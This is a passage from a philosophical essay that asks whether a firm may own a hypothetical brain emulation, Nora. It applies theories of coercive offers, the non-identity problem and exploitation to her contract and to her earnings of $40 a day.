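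However, Nora, unlike penicillin in a warehouse, might be able to leave by herself. If she could copy herself to another company over an open connection, the firm would be putting an obstacle in her way by closing it, not merely failing to hand something over. If no other company could run her, the better starting point wouldn't be feasible and the firm would only be exploiting her. Even then, it would matter whether the firm had chosen an incompatible file format in order to trap her. Zimmerman thinks the proposer's intention matters in at least some cases. A prosecutor makes a coercive offer if he brings a serious charge he knows to be weak just to frighten a suspect into a plea bargain, but not if he believes in the charge and thinks of the bargain later.

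If every company demanded ownership, Nora would get the same terms from another company even without this firm's proposal, so no single firm would be keeping her from anything better. Zimmerman allows us to remove the whole type of proposal instead, if we can tell what the world would be like without it. The companies might then be jointly coercing emulations, for example by lobbying against laws that would let emulations rent computing time.

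Zimmerman's account may still depend on rights. An editor at the journal that published his article suggested two cases to him. In one, a thief steals a car that its owner needs to earn a living, and offers to return it if the owner does a disagreeable task. In the other, the person who needs the car had stolen it years earlier, and the original owner takes it back before making the same offer. The thief in the first case plainly coerces. Zimmerman says he isn't sure about the second. Nora's firm will say it resembles the original owner, because it is taking back computing time that always belonged to it. Anyone who finds this persuasive is using the firm's rights to decide whether it coerces her.

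The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that the dispute over coercive offers may be largely verbal. The coercion may come from whatever keeps the recipient from a better bargaining position, rather than from the offer itself. If so, the firm coerces Nora as soon as it locks her in, before it proposes anything.

### Feinberg's millionaire

Feinberg thinks an offer can coerce even when the proposer had no part in the recipient's troubles. In his example, a mother can't afford the surgery that would save her child, and a lecherous millionaire offers to pay for it if she becomes his mistress for a while. The millionaire didn't make the child ill or set the surgeon's price, so on Zimmerman's account he exploits her without coercing her. Feinberg replies that, from her point of view, the choice is the same as if a gunman had aimed at a healthy child and made the same demand.

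Feinberg argues that the millionaire's offer increases the woman's freedom overall, by giving her a choice she didn't have before, and also forces her to do what he wants. He rejects the objection that an offer can't be coercive unless it reduces freedom. So Nora's firm can't refute the charge of coercion just by showing that the contract gives her an extra option.

To keep ordinary job offers from counting as coercive, Feinberg looks at how bad the alternatives are and how far apart they are. A contented employee who moves from New York to Houston for more pay is choosing between two goods, and nobody coerces him even if the new job is irresistible. The mother is choosing between two evils, one of them far worse. He assigns rough numbers to such choices, and the same can be done for Nora. The figures below are only illustrative:

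| | Owned indefinitely | Six months' work, then freedom |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost of signing | 10 | 1 |
| Cost of being stopped | 15 | 15 |
| Gap between them | 5 | 14 |
| Total burden | 25 | 16 |
| Least she can lose | 10 | 1 |

The gap measures how strongly the proposal pushes Nora toward signing. It can't also measure coercion, because it is larger for the milder contract, which can't be the more coercive one. Alan Fuchs, whom Feinberg quotes, shows this with a club full of millionaires. The first will pay if the mother becomes his mistress, another if she kisses him, and the last if she pours him a brandy. The smaller the demand, the easier her decision and the less she is coerced. Feinberg agrees that the total burden and the least she can lose are better measures of how unwilling her consent is. By both measures, indefinite ownership is much worse for Nora than six months' work.

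Even if the firm's proposal is coercive, Nora's signature may still be valid. Feinberg holds that the mother's consent remains legally valid, so the millionaire isn't guilty of rape, while the gunman would be. He thinks consent is almost always invalid when the proposer deliberately created the vulnerability he exploits, but often valid when he merely found it. The firm created Nora's vulnerability. Because it also created Nora, it never made a secure person insecure, but it could have started her on machines she was free to leave.

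Kiener reports in *Coercion* that defenders of non-moral accounts often admit that they can't directly explain when coercion voids consent, and may need some moral judgment to do so. So although Zimmerman and Feinberg can describe the pressure on Nora without first deciding what the firm owes her, that description doesn't settle whether she is bound.

### Wertheimer and the surgery objection

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the standard starting point for later work, makes a moral judgment part of the definition of coercion. It sets two conditions. The proposer must threaten to make the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights, and she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Whether the second condition is met depends on what the proposer demands. In Kiener's examples, a threat to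 trample your flowers doesn't entitle you to kill someone, but a threat to cut off your arm may entitle you to damage a car.

Nora plainly meets the second condition, because nobody could reasonably expect her to let the firm stop her. Whether she meets the first depends again on whether stopping her would violate her rights.

Wertheimer and Miller (2014) argue in *There are (STILL) no coercive offers* that having no alternative doesn't by itself void consent, so the first condition can't be dropped. They use the familiar case of a patient who will die without surgery. Her consent is valid, they argue, because the surgeon isn't proposing to violate her rights if she says no.

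This objection seems to threaten Serena Olsaretti's view that a choice isn't voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. According to Kiener, Olsaretti uses an objective list of needs to decide what is acceptable. Nora needs computing time as much as a human needs food, so being stopped is surely unacceptable. If she signs to avoid it, she doesn't sign voluntarily, and we can say so without deciding whether the firm may stop her, which is an advantage over Wertheimer's account. But if Nora loves the work and would sign even if she could rent a machine elsewhere, she signs voluntarily, because the lack of an alternative isn't why she signs.

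But the patient also agrees because the alternative is unacceptable. Someone who accepts Olsaretti's view can say that the patient's consent is valid even though her choice isn't voluntary. They then have to give up the usual rule that valid consent must be voluntary, at least in this sense. And if the patient's consent can be valid without being voluntary, showing that Nora's choice is involuntary isn't enough to show that her consent is invalid.

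Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, imagines a customer who wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In the first case, he tells the owner that he will stop coming if she keeps him out, which would lose the club $1,000 in profit. In the second, he says that he will spread false rumors, which would also cost the club $1,000. The owner can't afford the loss, so she lets him in. Her options are equally poor in both cases, but her consent is valid only in the first, because the customer may take his business elsewhere but may not lie about the club.

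The surgeon is like the customer who stays away, except that he doesn't make the patient's position worse at all. The firm would make Nora's position worse by stopping her.

The firm may reply that Nora's need for computing is like a patient's disease, and that the firm provides the treatment. Suppose a hospital saves a dying woman with an artificial heart, which it runs by remote control. She can easily pay the running costs. A year later, the hospital says it will switch the heart off unless she agrees to work for it for the rest of her life. She would have died without the heart, and the hospital owns the equipment that controls it. Still, this is nothing like asking her to consent to surgery, and almost everyone would say that her agreement was void. Saving her life didn't entitle the hospital to threaten it later, and the same is true of the firm, which started Nora's.

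The effects of treating consent as void also matter. If the patient's consent were void, the surgeon would have to leave the patient to die, so the rule would harm the person it was supposed to protect. Voiding Nora's contract would leave her running without an owner if the firm is not allowed to stop her. If the firm is allowed to stop her, voiding the contract could end her life, and her position is much closer to the patient's.

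### What Nora could complain about

On two recent accounts, the fault lies in how the proposer obtained the consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the view in Pallikkathayil's *The Possibility of Choice* (2011): a coercer's proposal has force only because he proposes to do something that the victim should have the right to veto. If Nora should be able to veto being stopped, the firm is using its disregard of that veto to get her signature on a contract that takes the veto away for good.

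Dougherty proposes the Complaint Principle, under which a person's consent is normally invalid if three conditions are met: she gives it only because someone has attached a penalty to refusing, she has a legitimate complaint about this, and her complaint concerns how the penalty affects her incentives. The last condition excludes irrelevant complaints. If the nightclub customer had promised never to threaten a boycott and then threatened one, the owner could complain about the broken promise, but her consent would still be valid.

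This principle covers several ways the firm might try to avoid making a threat. In one of Dougherty's cases, a man knows he will lose his temper and smash someone's glasses if she doesn't let him pinch her, and he warns her out of real concern. In another, the victim has only heard of the man's reputation for smashing glasses. In both, the consent to the pinch is invalid. So it wouldn't help the firm to present the stopping as a regrettable fact about its billing system, or to say nothing and rely on Nora having heard what happened to the last emulation that refused.

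Dougherty also sees no reason to require that the penalty be severe. On this view, if the firm had no right to pause Nora for an hour, and she signed only to avoid the pause, her consent would be void. Wertheimer would probably disagree, since Nora could reasonably put up with an hour's pause. Dougherty's later book, *Consent under Duress* (2024), returns to minor duress, also covers duress from natural causes and social norms, and argues that acting on consent given under duress is misconduct in a broad range of cases.

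Consent given under duress is sometimes valid. Dougherty imagines a bully who will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. The bystander can't stop the bully, and the woman asks him to smash the teapot. Her consent is valid because he is doing what she really wants in circumstances he can't control. Suppose a government deletes every emulation that has no registered owner, and Nora asks a friend to register as her owner. Her consent to the registration is valid, although she would never have given it without the threat. The firm can't use this exception, because it decides whether to stop running her. The friend couldn't use it to demand her earnings either, because the government didn't require him to take them.

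### Asking before and after Nora starts

Before Nora starts, the firm can ask only the source person. The table below assumes that the source person is competent and well informed, and that the firm hasn't already promised to run her scan.

| Test | Source person, asked before Nora starts | Nora, asked after she starts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted baseline | Offer: the scan would otherwise stay unused | Threat if she would otherwise keep running; offer if companies routinely stop those who refuse |
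| Moral baseline | Offer: the firm needn't run the scan | Threat if the firm may not stop her; offer if it may |
| Zimmerman | Coercive only if the firm keeps her from better providers | Coercive if the firm's control of the file keeps others from running her on better terms |
| Feinberg | Coercive if she regards both ownership and never being run as great evils | Coercive, if she regards ownership as an evil |
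| Wertheimer | Not coerced | Coerced if stopping her would violate her rights |
| Olsaretti | Voluntary, unless she signs because emulation is her only way to survive | Not voluntary if she signs to avoid being stopped |
| Pallikkathayil | No veto overridden | Wrongful if she should be able to veto being stopped |
| Dougherty | No invalidating penalty | Void if she signs only to avoid being stopped and can legitimately complain of that penalty |

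The firm does much better in the first column, because it doesn't owe the source person an emulation. The hardest case is a dying woman who believes the emulation will be her and can find only one company to make it. She has no more choice than the surgical patient. The firm may be exploiting her, but unless it has shut out its competitors, it isn't coercing her on Zimmerman's account or threatening her on the moral baseline.

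A well-advised firm would therefore get the source person's signature before the scan. But suppose Nora wakes up, reads the contract, and refuses to honor it. The firm can still make her comply only by threatening to stop running her. If the source person's signature doesn't bind her, that threat is no more legitimate than it would have been without a contract.

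## The child created to be a slave: the non-identity problem from 1974

Suppose now that Nora signed nothing and nobody asked the source person either. The firm defends its ownership only by pointing out that it would never have run her without owning her and that her life is worth living.

Nozick rejected this kind of defense in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), while discussing the argument that people may eat farm animals because the animals would never have lived if farmers hadn't bred them for food. He thought the same reasoning plainly failed for humans. "An existing person has claims", he wrote, even against people who created him in order to violate those claims. The remark is about how creators must treat someone who already exists. It doesn't settle whether they did wrong by creating him for that purpose, which has turned out to be a much harder question.

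### Kavka's couple

Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) supplied the example that philosophers still use. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, a wealthy man offers a couple $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave. They sign a binding contract and carry it out. The child suffers in slavery, but its life is worth living. In a 2010 blog discussion, *ethics of procreation*, the couple want the money for a yacht and can't revoke the contract.

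Kavka calls what they do "outrageous", but the obvious explanation, that they do something terrible to the child, faces a problem. They conceived this child only for the money, so without the contract they would not have had it. Even if they had decided to have a child for its own sake, they would almost certainly have conceived at another moment, from a different egg and sperm, and so had a different child. Kavka calls this the precariousness of existence, and credits Robert Adams, Derek Parfit and Thomas Schwartz with independently discovering the surprising argument that rests on it.

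Nobody in this story asks the child to agree to anything, so it lets us judge the firm's appeal to existence by itself.

### Four claims that can't all be true

The difficulty is that each of these claims is plausible:

1. The couple acts wrongly.
2. An act is wrong only if it wrongs someone.
3. An act wrongs someone only if it makes that person worse off.
4. The couple makes nobody worse off.

If the couple acts wrongly, they must wrong someone, and so they must make someone worse off. The only person they could have made worse off is the child. But the child has a life worth living and would not otherwise have existed, so the couple hasn't made the child worse off. So at least one of the four claims is false, and the non-identity problem is the problem of working out which.

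In the standard example, from *The Non-Identity Problem* (Parfit, 1984), a 14-year-old girl chooses to have a child and means it no harm. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start, though its life will be worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that one a better start. Parfit thinks she should have waited, although her choice was not worse for the child she had. He concludes that we must give up the view that "what is bad must be bad for someone." He suggests instead that, if the same number of people would live either way, an outcome is worse if the people who live have worse lives than the people who would otherwise have lived.

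That explains the objection to the girl's choice, but not what is wrong with Kavka's couple if they would otherwise have had no children, because the number of people then differs. Parfit wanted a wider theory to cover such cases. The simplest candidate is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing overall. On that view, provided nobody else loses, the couple improves the world by selling the child, because the child's life is worth living and so adds wellbeing. Their only mistake is passing up something better, such as raising a free child. By the same reasoning, a thousand owned Noras are better than none. So Parfit's claim that an outcome can be bad without being bad for anyone doesn't by itself explain why selling the child is outrageous.

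### Creating someone merely as a means

Kavka's own answer is to extend Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. The extended rule also forbids treating the creation of a rational being merely as a means. The couple breaks it by having a child to pay for a yacht. The rule applies even though the child doesn't exist when they sign, because it covers the act of creating someone.

The word "merely" matters because people have always had children partly to help on the farm or to inherit the title, and most also cared about the children for their own sake. Nora's firm is closer to Kavka's couple, since it wants her to exist because she will bring in $14,600 a year.

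But a second company could also start emulations purely for profit, collect the cost of starting each one plus a modest fee from her first months of earnings, and then let her go wherever she likes. Its motive for creating her is no nobler than the firm's, yet it does not seem to treat her merely as a means. The two companies differ in what they plan to do with her afterwards. If we apply Kavka's rule by judging those plans, we already need to know why owning her is wrong, which the rule can't explain.

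Some later answers also consider the creator's attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Wasserman's view that a parent who has a child with an impairment may do no wrong after carefully weighing the child's hardships against the good things in its life. This is a sensible requirement for parents, but it is too easy for owners to meet. A fond owner could think hard about Nora's hardships, sincerely conclude that her life would be good on balance, and own her anyway.

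### Wronging someone without making them worse off

James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can violate a person's rights without leaving that person worse off. In an example he took from Adams, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life but still wronged him, because discrimination is unfair and stigmatizing whatever its effect on his other interests. In the same way, if everyone has a right not to be a slave, Kavka's couple violates the child's right even though the child would not otherwise have existed.

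Smith existed before the airline refused him, while the child did not exist before the couple signed. This difference affects when the right begins, but the child has it by the time anyone enslaves it. Like the child, Smith owes his present life to the wrong, because he would have died in the crash if the airline had respected his right.

Parfit raises a different worry about rights. Suppose the 14-year-old girl's child has a right to a good start in life. The girl could not have fulfilled it, since she could not have had that child when she was older, and it seems odd to say that she violated a right that nobody could fulfill. This worry doesn't carry over to slavery. The child's right to be free is perfectly easy to fulfill, because the man who bought it can let it go. Nora's firm can do the same for her on any day it chooses. (Parfit also argues that a child who is glad to be alive could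 waive the right, but it must have the right before it can waive it.)

A harder objection concerns an enslaved couple who cannot escape. Any child they have will be born a slave. If it is wrong to create someone whose right to freedom others will violate, this couple does wrong by having a child, and few people would want to say so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a sign that the appeal to rights proves too much.

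It does prove too much if creating the child is itself the violation. But the person who enslaves the child and violates its right is the master, not the enslaved parents. Kavka's couple chose to sign a contract and deliver the child to its owner under it. An emulation can have blameless creators too. Suppose a country's law makes every emulation the property of the state, and a woman starts one of her dying brother because he begged her to. He may have a complaint against the state, but hardly against her. Nora's firm is harder to defend than any of these people because it both creates her and owns her.

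According to the same encyclopedia entry, Ingmar Persson doubts that rights can settle such cases, because parents have rights too. A couple who knowingly have a deaf child may be exercising their freedom to reproduce, and we can't respect both that freedom and a right of the child not to exist in that condition. The firm could similarly claim a right to run its own files on its own machines. But a right to run Nora need not include a right to keep her, just as a right to have children does not include a right to sell them.

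### The option of a free child

So far we have granted that the couple makes nobody worse off, but Melinda Roberts denies this. In *Modal Ethics Part I: The Nonidentity Problem*, Roberts (2016) argues that we may have to consider a third outcome when comparing two. The couple compares selling the child with having no child, but leaves out having the child and keeping it free, which would have been much better for the child than slavery.

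The obvious reply is that a couple who had never signed would have conceived a different child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Roberts wrote, answers in two steps, calling the child Harry:

1. Nothing in the laws of physics prevents the couple from refusing the contract and still conceiving at exactly the same time and in the same way. If they did, Harry would exist and be free.
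2. It is extremely unlikely that this would happen. But just before they conceived under the contract, it was also extremely unlikely that Harry would result. The two tiny chances are about equal, so they cancel out.

Suppose Harry's chance of existing is one in 100 million either way, and his life would be worth 20 units as a slave and 80 as a free man. His expected benefit is 20 divided by 100 million under the contract and 80 divided by 100 million without it. Both are tiny, but the second is four times as large, so the free option was better for Harry before conception.

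This calculation may not satisfy Harry himself. Looking back, he can see that almost any change in his parents' plans would have produced someone else, so without the contract he would almost certainly never have lived. Whether he has a complaint therefore depends on whether we judge the choice from before or after it was made, and philosophers disagree about that.

For Nora we don't have to decide, because her existence isn't precarious in this way. The firm has her file. If it starts the file on the same machine on the same morning but then doesn't treat her as property, the same Nora wakes with the same memories. She is equally likely to exist under either plan. Doubts about whether a copy is the source person make no difference, since both plans begin with the same run.

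### Better terms that the firm refuses

The firm can still insist that Nora could not have existed on better terms, because it would never have offered her any. That prediction may be true, but we still have to ask what it excuses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the same defense of Kavka's couple, who would have had no child without the contract. It replies that the defense may be right about what the couple would have done, but doesn't show that they left Harry no worse off. Theorists have widely rejected the simple test of asking what would have happened otherwise. Suppose two gunmen are waiting to kill the same man. The first shoots him, but if he hadn't, the second would have done so a moment later. The victim is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, yet the first gunman has obviously harmed him.

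The firm's case is weaker than the gunman's in one way, because the firm itself controlled what would otherwise have happened to Nora. A factory owner whose worker loses a hand in an unguarded machine might say that he would never have opened the factory if he had been required to fit a guard, so without the danger the worker would have had no job. That is at least relevant if the guard was ruinously expensive, but if it cost fifty dollars and he just didn't like the look of it, he is presenting his own stubbornness as something outside his control.

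The firm could afford to free Nora after seven months. She repays her starting cost in about six, and thirty more days of work would earn the firm a $1,200 profit, about 16% of its outlay. So "she could not have existed on better terms" means only that the firm preferred not to offer them.

If starting her had instead cost $1,460,000 and everything else stayed the same, she would need 100 years to pay it back at $40 a day. A firm that had to break even could then truthfully say that it couldn't run her and release her after six months. The firm didn't invent this limit, and it might justify asking for a share of her earnings for a very long time. But the firm could collect that share without any power to alter her mind, delete her or forbid her to work elsewhere, so even here the cost doesn't explain why it has to own her.

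A firm could also sell Nora to a customer before it starts her, under a contract as irrevocable as the one Kavka's couple signed, and then say on the day she wakes that it is no longer free to release her. But it was free not to sign, and someone who has promised to deliver a person as property has a very good reason to break the promise.

The firm does not necessarily wrong Nora whenever it could have treated her better. Parents can nearly always do a little more for their children, and a company that freed an emulation after seven months when it could have managed six would not be doing anything outrageous. On Roberts's formulation, an act is wrong only if some available alternative was better for someone, but such an alternative isn't enough to make the act wrong. The case against the firm also requires that it owed Nora the better terms it withheld, which is much easier to believe about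 her freedom than about an extra month's pay.

### Accepting that the couple did no wrong

A few philosophers, including David Heyd and David Boonin, accept the other claims but deny that the couple acts wrongly. Heyd and Boonin argue for this in different ways, and neither argument implies a right to own the child.

Heyd (1992), in *Genethics*, holds that things have value only for actual people. He concludes that decisions about whether to create people, how many, and of what kind can't wrong the people created, and that humans who make such decisions have no duty "beyond that to their own selves". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applies this even to lives not worth living, because he thinks we can't compare a life with never existing. Some of his language suggests that he would apply it even if the parents could have given the same child a better life, so Roberts's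 free Harry probably wouldn't change his mind.

Heyd's view helps the firm less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, he says that choices to create such people are neither wrong nor permissible, because they fall outside ordinary ethics. Second, his argument covers only decisions about the existence, number and identity of future people. It may excuse the couple for conceiving the child, but it doesn't excuse them for handing the child to its owner, because by then the child is an actual person with interests of its own.

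Boonin (2019) takes a narrower position in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*. He treats the problem as five plausible premises that yield an implausible conclusion, and argues that we do best to accept the conclusion, but only for lives that are not worse than no life at all. According to the encyclopedia, he also explains why we resist the conclusion in cases such as the slave child's. In his view, people who live badly have usually been made worse off by somebody. In non-identity cases they haven't, but we find this hard to keep in mind, so we mistakenly think they have been wronged.

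According to the encyclopedia's reply, philosophers have clearly understood the distinction for decades and still think such choices wrong. Kavka's case gives us a further reason to doubt Boonin's diagnosis. We may be reacting to the couple's decision to conceive, as he supposes, but we may also be reacting to the sale, the delivery and the years of slavery, which are wrongs of an ordinary kind. Someone could accept Boonin's conclusion about the conception and still be outraged by everything that followed.

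### What surveys have found

Surveys can partly test whether people judge these cases by confusing them with ordinary ones. Doolabh, Caviola, Savulescu and colleagues (2019) recruited participants for *Is the Non-Identity Problem Relevant to Public Health and Policy?* through an advertisement in the online magazine Aeon. Of the 1,313 people who began the survey, 763 finished it. They were an unusual group, since half had graduate degrees and a fifth had already read about the non-identity problem.

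The main question was about the Zika virus, which can damage a fetus when a pregnant woman catches it. Participants chose between funding mosquito repellent, which would protect children whom women were going to have anyway, and funding contraception, which would let women delay pregnancy and so have different children later. They answered on a seven-point scale, where 7 was the strongest preference for repellent, then read an explanation of the non-identity problem and answered again. Overall, 52% preferred repellent and 37% contraception. After the explanation, the average rose only from 4.26 to 4.40, and the share with no preference rose from 11% to 19%.

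Only 135 participants mentioned non-identity when they explained their second answers, and 116 of those said it had not influenced them. Among these 135, non-identity didn't influence 66% of those who preferred repellent and 95% of those who preferred contraception, but these percentages don't describe the whole sample.

Participants also judged Parfit's 14-year-old girl and another of his cases, Depletion, in which a community uses up resources and people born centuries later live much less well. Those people would never have existed under a policy of conservation. The average answers were as follows, with 1 meaning "strongly agree" and 7 "strongly disagree":

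| Statement | 14-year-old girl | Depletion |
|---|---:|---:|
| The choice is wrong | 4.05 | 2.53 |
| It harms the child or the future people | 3.95 | 2.37 |
| They could blame whoever made the choice | 3.74 | 2.11 |

Most participants thought depletion harms people, although nobody in either case is harmed on the usual comparative account of harm. Doolabh and colleagues suggest that participants either misunderstood the problem or don't think harming people requires making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Some philosophers share the second view. Elizabeth Harman, for instance, counts causing someone pain or disease as harm even if that person could not otherwise have existed.

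The data offer a little support for Boonin. Participants who had already read about the non-identity problem were somewhat less inclined to say that depletion harms future people, as he would predict of people who keep the oddity in mind. But the correlation was only 0.12, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in answers.

None of the questions concerned slavery. Responses to the girl and depletion cases differed greatly even though the cases have much the same structure, which suggests that people respond strongly to features other than identity. Kavka's case has many such features. If participants condemned his couple, we couldn't tell whether they had dismissed the non-identity problem or were reacting to the sale of a child. A better test would ask one group about parents who sell a child they already have and another about parents who conceive a child in order to sell it.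 If both groups were equally harsh, that would be some evidence that it makes no difference to them whether the child's existence depends on the contract.

Experiments with money don't fill this gap. Kopec and Bruner (2022) had people divide a dollar with a stranger. In one version, the amount people gave determined which of eleven strangers received it, and the others never learned of the experiment. People gave 15.5% on average in that version and 23.4% in the ordinary one, which suggested that they felt less obliged when their choice also picked the recipient. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025), in *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, repeated this with 823 people and added a version in which chance picked one of the eleven. Comparisons of each person's decisions showed that people gave about one cent less in both versions with eleven strangers than in the ordinary game.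 Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota therefore attribute the drop to the larger pool of recipients and conclude that most people don't think identity matters. However, all eleven strangers would have existed whatever people gave, and missing out on a few cents is not much like never being born. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota also asked about animals bred only for food, the case behind Nozick's remark, but their main analysis treated only depletion as a clear non-identity case.

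### Starting Nora and owning her

Running Nora as the firm's property involves several acts, though the firm speaks of it as one. The firm starts her at nine o'clock one morning, and from then on it takes her earnings and stops her from leaving. These acts need separate justifications.

The non-identity problem arises only for starting Nora, not for owning her. To ask whether starting her made her worse off, we have to compare her life with no life, or else follow Roberts and look for a third option. To ask whether owning her makes her worse off, we compare her life as property with her life as a free person who is already running, and she is plainly better off free. We don't need Woodward's argument or Roberts's to see this, and someone who agrees with Boonin that starting her was innocent can still say that owning her wrongs her by making her worse off. The same is true of the wealthy man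 in Kavka's story, who can free the child on any day of its life.

Many people who were born into slavery would never have existed without it, because their parents would never have met. Nobody thinks this gave their owners any right to keep them.

The first act's being good for someone doesn't make the second permissible, even though the firm would not have done the first without intending the second. Parents may have a second child in the hope that one of its kidneys will save the first. Having the child may be fine, and they may even love it, but they still can't take the kidney just because they would not have had the child otherwise. Applied to Nora, Nozick's remark means that even if the firm did nothing wrong at nine o'clock, she has a claim against it at one minute past.

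Under a rule that let every emulation go free at one minute past nine, firms might start fewer of them. People who accept the total view will count the missing lives as a loss. Others will agree with the philosopher Jan Narveson that morality favors making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On that view nobody has lost anything, because emulations that are never run don't exist to be deprived. The number might not fall much anyway, since a firm can make money from Nora in seven months and then release her.

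The two acts would be harder to separate if the firm had nothing left to do after starting her. Suppose it ran Nora on a sealed machine that sent her earnings to its bank account and that nobody, including the firm, could open. Then no one could free her, and any wrong would have to lie in building the machine and starting her inside it. Doing that could still be wrong. Parfit imagines someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later, and he holds that it makes no difference that the child didn't exist when the glass was left. The child would have existed with or without the glass, whereas the firm will say that it would not have started Nora without the seal. But it could have started the same file on a machine that opened, so this is another case of better terms that it refused to offer. In practice a firm would want to repair Nora, move her to newer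 hardware and perhaps sell her, so it would need to be able to open the machine, and as long as it could, it would be choosing each day whether to go on owning her.

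## Bargains that are unfair though both sides gain: exploitation theory from the 1990s

Nora's firm could have given her better terms and still made a profit, but it wanted more. Whether or not it threatened her, it seems to have taken unfair advantage of her. When exploitation leaves the victim worse off, it is fairly easy to see what is wrong with it. In *Exploitation* (1996), Alan Wertheimer, whose earlier account of coercion was based on rights, concentrated on bargains that both sides accept and gain from. The firm will say that its bargain with Nora is one of these.

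### The price of a rope

In *The Port Caledonia and The Anna*, an English case of 1903, a ship in danger needed help from a tug, and the tug's master demanded "£1,000 or no rope." The ship's master agreed. The court set the agreement aside as inequitable and awarded £200 instead.

Both sides gained from the original bargain, since the ship's master would rather lose £1,000 than his ship. The tug hadn't caused the danger, but the court objected to the price. In *Post v. Jones* (1856), the U.S. Supreme Court had similarly refused to uphold a bargain with the master of a wrecked ship when agreeing to it was "the price of safety". The Court still gave the rescuers half of what they had saved, plus freight on part of the voyage for the other half.

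To say that a price is unfair, we need some idea of a fair one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), John Locke thought in 1661 that a seller may charge the going market rate, even in a town close to famine, but may not charge one buyer more because that buyer is desperate. On this view, if anchors usually sell for £100, it is unjust to demand £5,000 from the captain of a ship in distress. Wertheimer's test is similar but uses a hypothetical market. The fair price is what the parties would have agreed to in a competitive market where neither was ignorant or under undue pressure. In the ship's case, that is roughly what the tug could have charged if several other tugs had been alongside.

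Wertheimer claims only that nobody who charges this price takes special advantage of the other side's predicament, not that the price is just in every respect. Courts don't follow his test exactly. They deliberately pay rescuers more than their expenses to encourage rescue, as Lennox-King explains in *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard*.

A ship's crew exists before anyone offers to rescue it, so we know what happens to it if there is no bargain. These ideas are hard to apply to Nora largely because her existence depends on the bargain.

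### Dividing $40 a day

Of the $100 a day that Nora earns, $40 is left after her running costs. Here are three ways to divide this surplus:

| Arrangement | Firm's share per day | Nora's share per day | Firm's share per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ownership | $40 | $0 | $14,600 |
| Equal split | $20 | $20 | $7,300 |
| Hosting at cost | $0 | $40 | $0 |

An equal split would repay the firm's $7,300 starting cost in exactly a year. If the firm hosted Nora at cost, it would never recover that money unless she repaid it separately, as a debt.

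Karl Marx would have said that Nora spends 60% of her working day keeping herself running and the other 40% working for the firm unpaid. His rate of exploitation, the surplus divided by the cost of maintaining the worker, is 67% in her case. Wertheimer would also ask what Nora would pay for computing if several companies could run her file, because a surplus alone doesn't establish exploitation. The companies would undercut one another until the fee was close to $60, and she would keep nearly all of the $40. Under ownership she in effect pays $100 a day for a service worth $60, because she can't go anywhere else.

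That result depends on the market we imagine. If the other companies could also start copies of Nora, they would compete for the customers who buy her work as well as for Nora's own business. The price of her work would then fall toward the cost of producing it, which is about $62 a day if each copy runs for ten years. Nora would keep almost nothing, and by Wertheimer's test nobody would be exploiting her.

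Ruth Sample finds the test conservative and too deferential to markets, Kuyumcuoğlu reports in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*. In one of Sample's examples, most husbands offer their brides an unequal share of the housework. That is the market rate, but it may still be unfair. Wertheimer can reply that his market is hypothetical and excludes undue pressure. But crowding could push Nora's income down to her running costs even if nobody deceived or pressured her.

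Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, applies Wertheimer's theory to Kavka's couple, who conceive a child in order to sell it as a slave. Rendall argues that they are monopolists selling above the market rate. They can "sell" existence to any possible child, while this child can get it only from them. If children could choose among parents, they would easily find some who didn't want a slave. Rendall considers the objection that, because there are infinitely many possible children, they would outbid one another, offering their freedom or their fingers for the chance to be born. He answers that most parents don't want their children's fingers, since part of the reward of raising children is seeing them enjoy having all ten.

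This is plausible about parents, but it doesn't help Nora. Firms do want her earnings, and if unused scans could bid for machines, some would offer everything. To get a sensible price out of Wertheimer's test, we have to imagine Nora already running and looking for a host. But then we are no longer pricing her existence, which is what the firm says it gave her.

### What happens if there is no deal

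An equal split may look like a way to avoid markets altogether. Economists often defend such splits with a theory of bargaining that John Nash published in 1950. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a seller won't sell her phone for less than $100 and a buyer won't pay more than $200. Nash's solution is the price that maximizes the product of their gains, which is $150, where each gains $50 and the product is 2,500. At $120, the seller gains $20 and the buyer gains $80, so the product is only 1,600.

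Each side's gain is measured from what it would have if they failed to agree, so the theory needs a value for that outcome. For a running Nora, the outcome might be that the firm stops her. Let *x* be the part of the $40 that she keeps, and let *V* be what going on living is worth to her each day, in dollars, apart from her earnings. She gains *V* + *x* by agreeing, and the firm gains 40 − *x*. The product of the two is largest when

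*x* = (40 − *V*) / 2.

If living were worth nothing to Nora apart from the money, she would get $20. If it were worth $20 a day, she would get $10, and at $40 or more she would get nothing. So under the theory, the more she wants to live, the less of her earnings she gets, and if she wants to live as much as most people do, the firm gets all of them.

Trying to equalize the gains themselves has the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a lost hiker who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water when staying alive is worth $1 million to him. He gets 99.9% of the total gain. If exploiting someone meant taking the larger share, the hiker would be exploiting the seller, and Nora, if she greatly values being alive, would be exploiting her owner.

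For a Nora who has never run, the missing value is the value of never existing. If Heyd is right that we can't compare a life with no life, we have no number for *V*, and the theory gives no answer. If we count never existing as zero, everything good in her life is part of her gain from the deal, so *V* is large and the firm again takes everything. Neither approach explains what is unfair about ownership.

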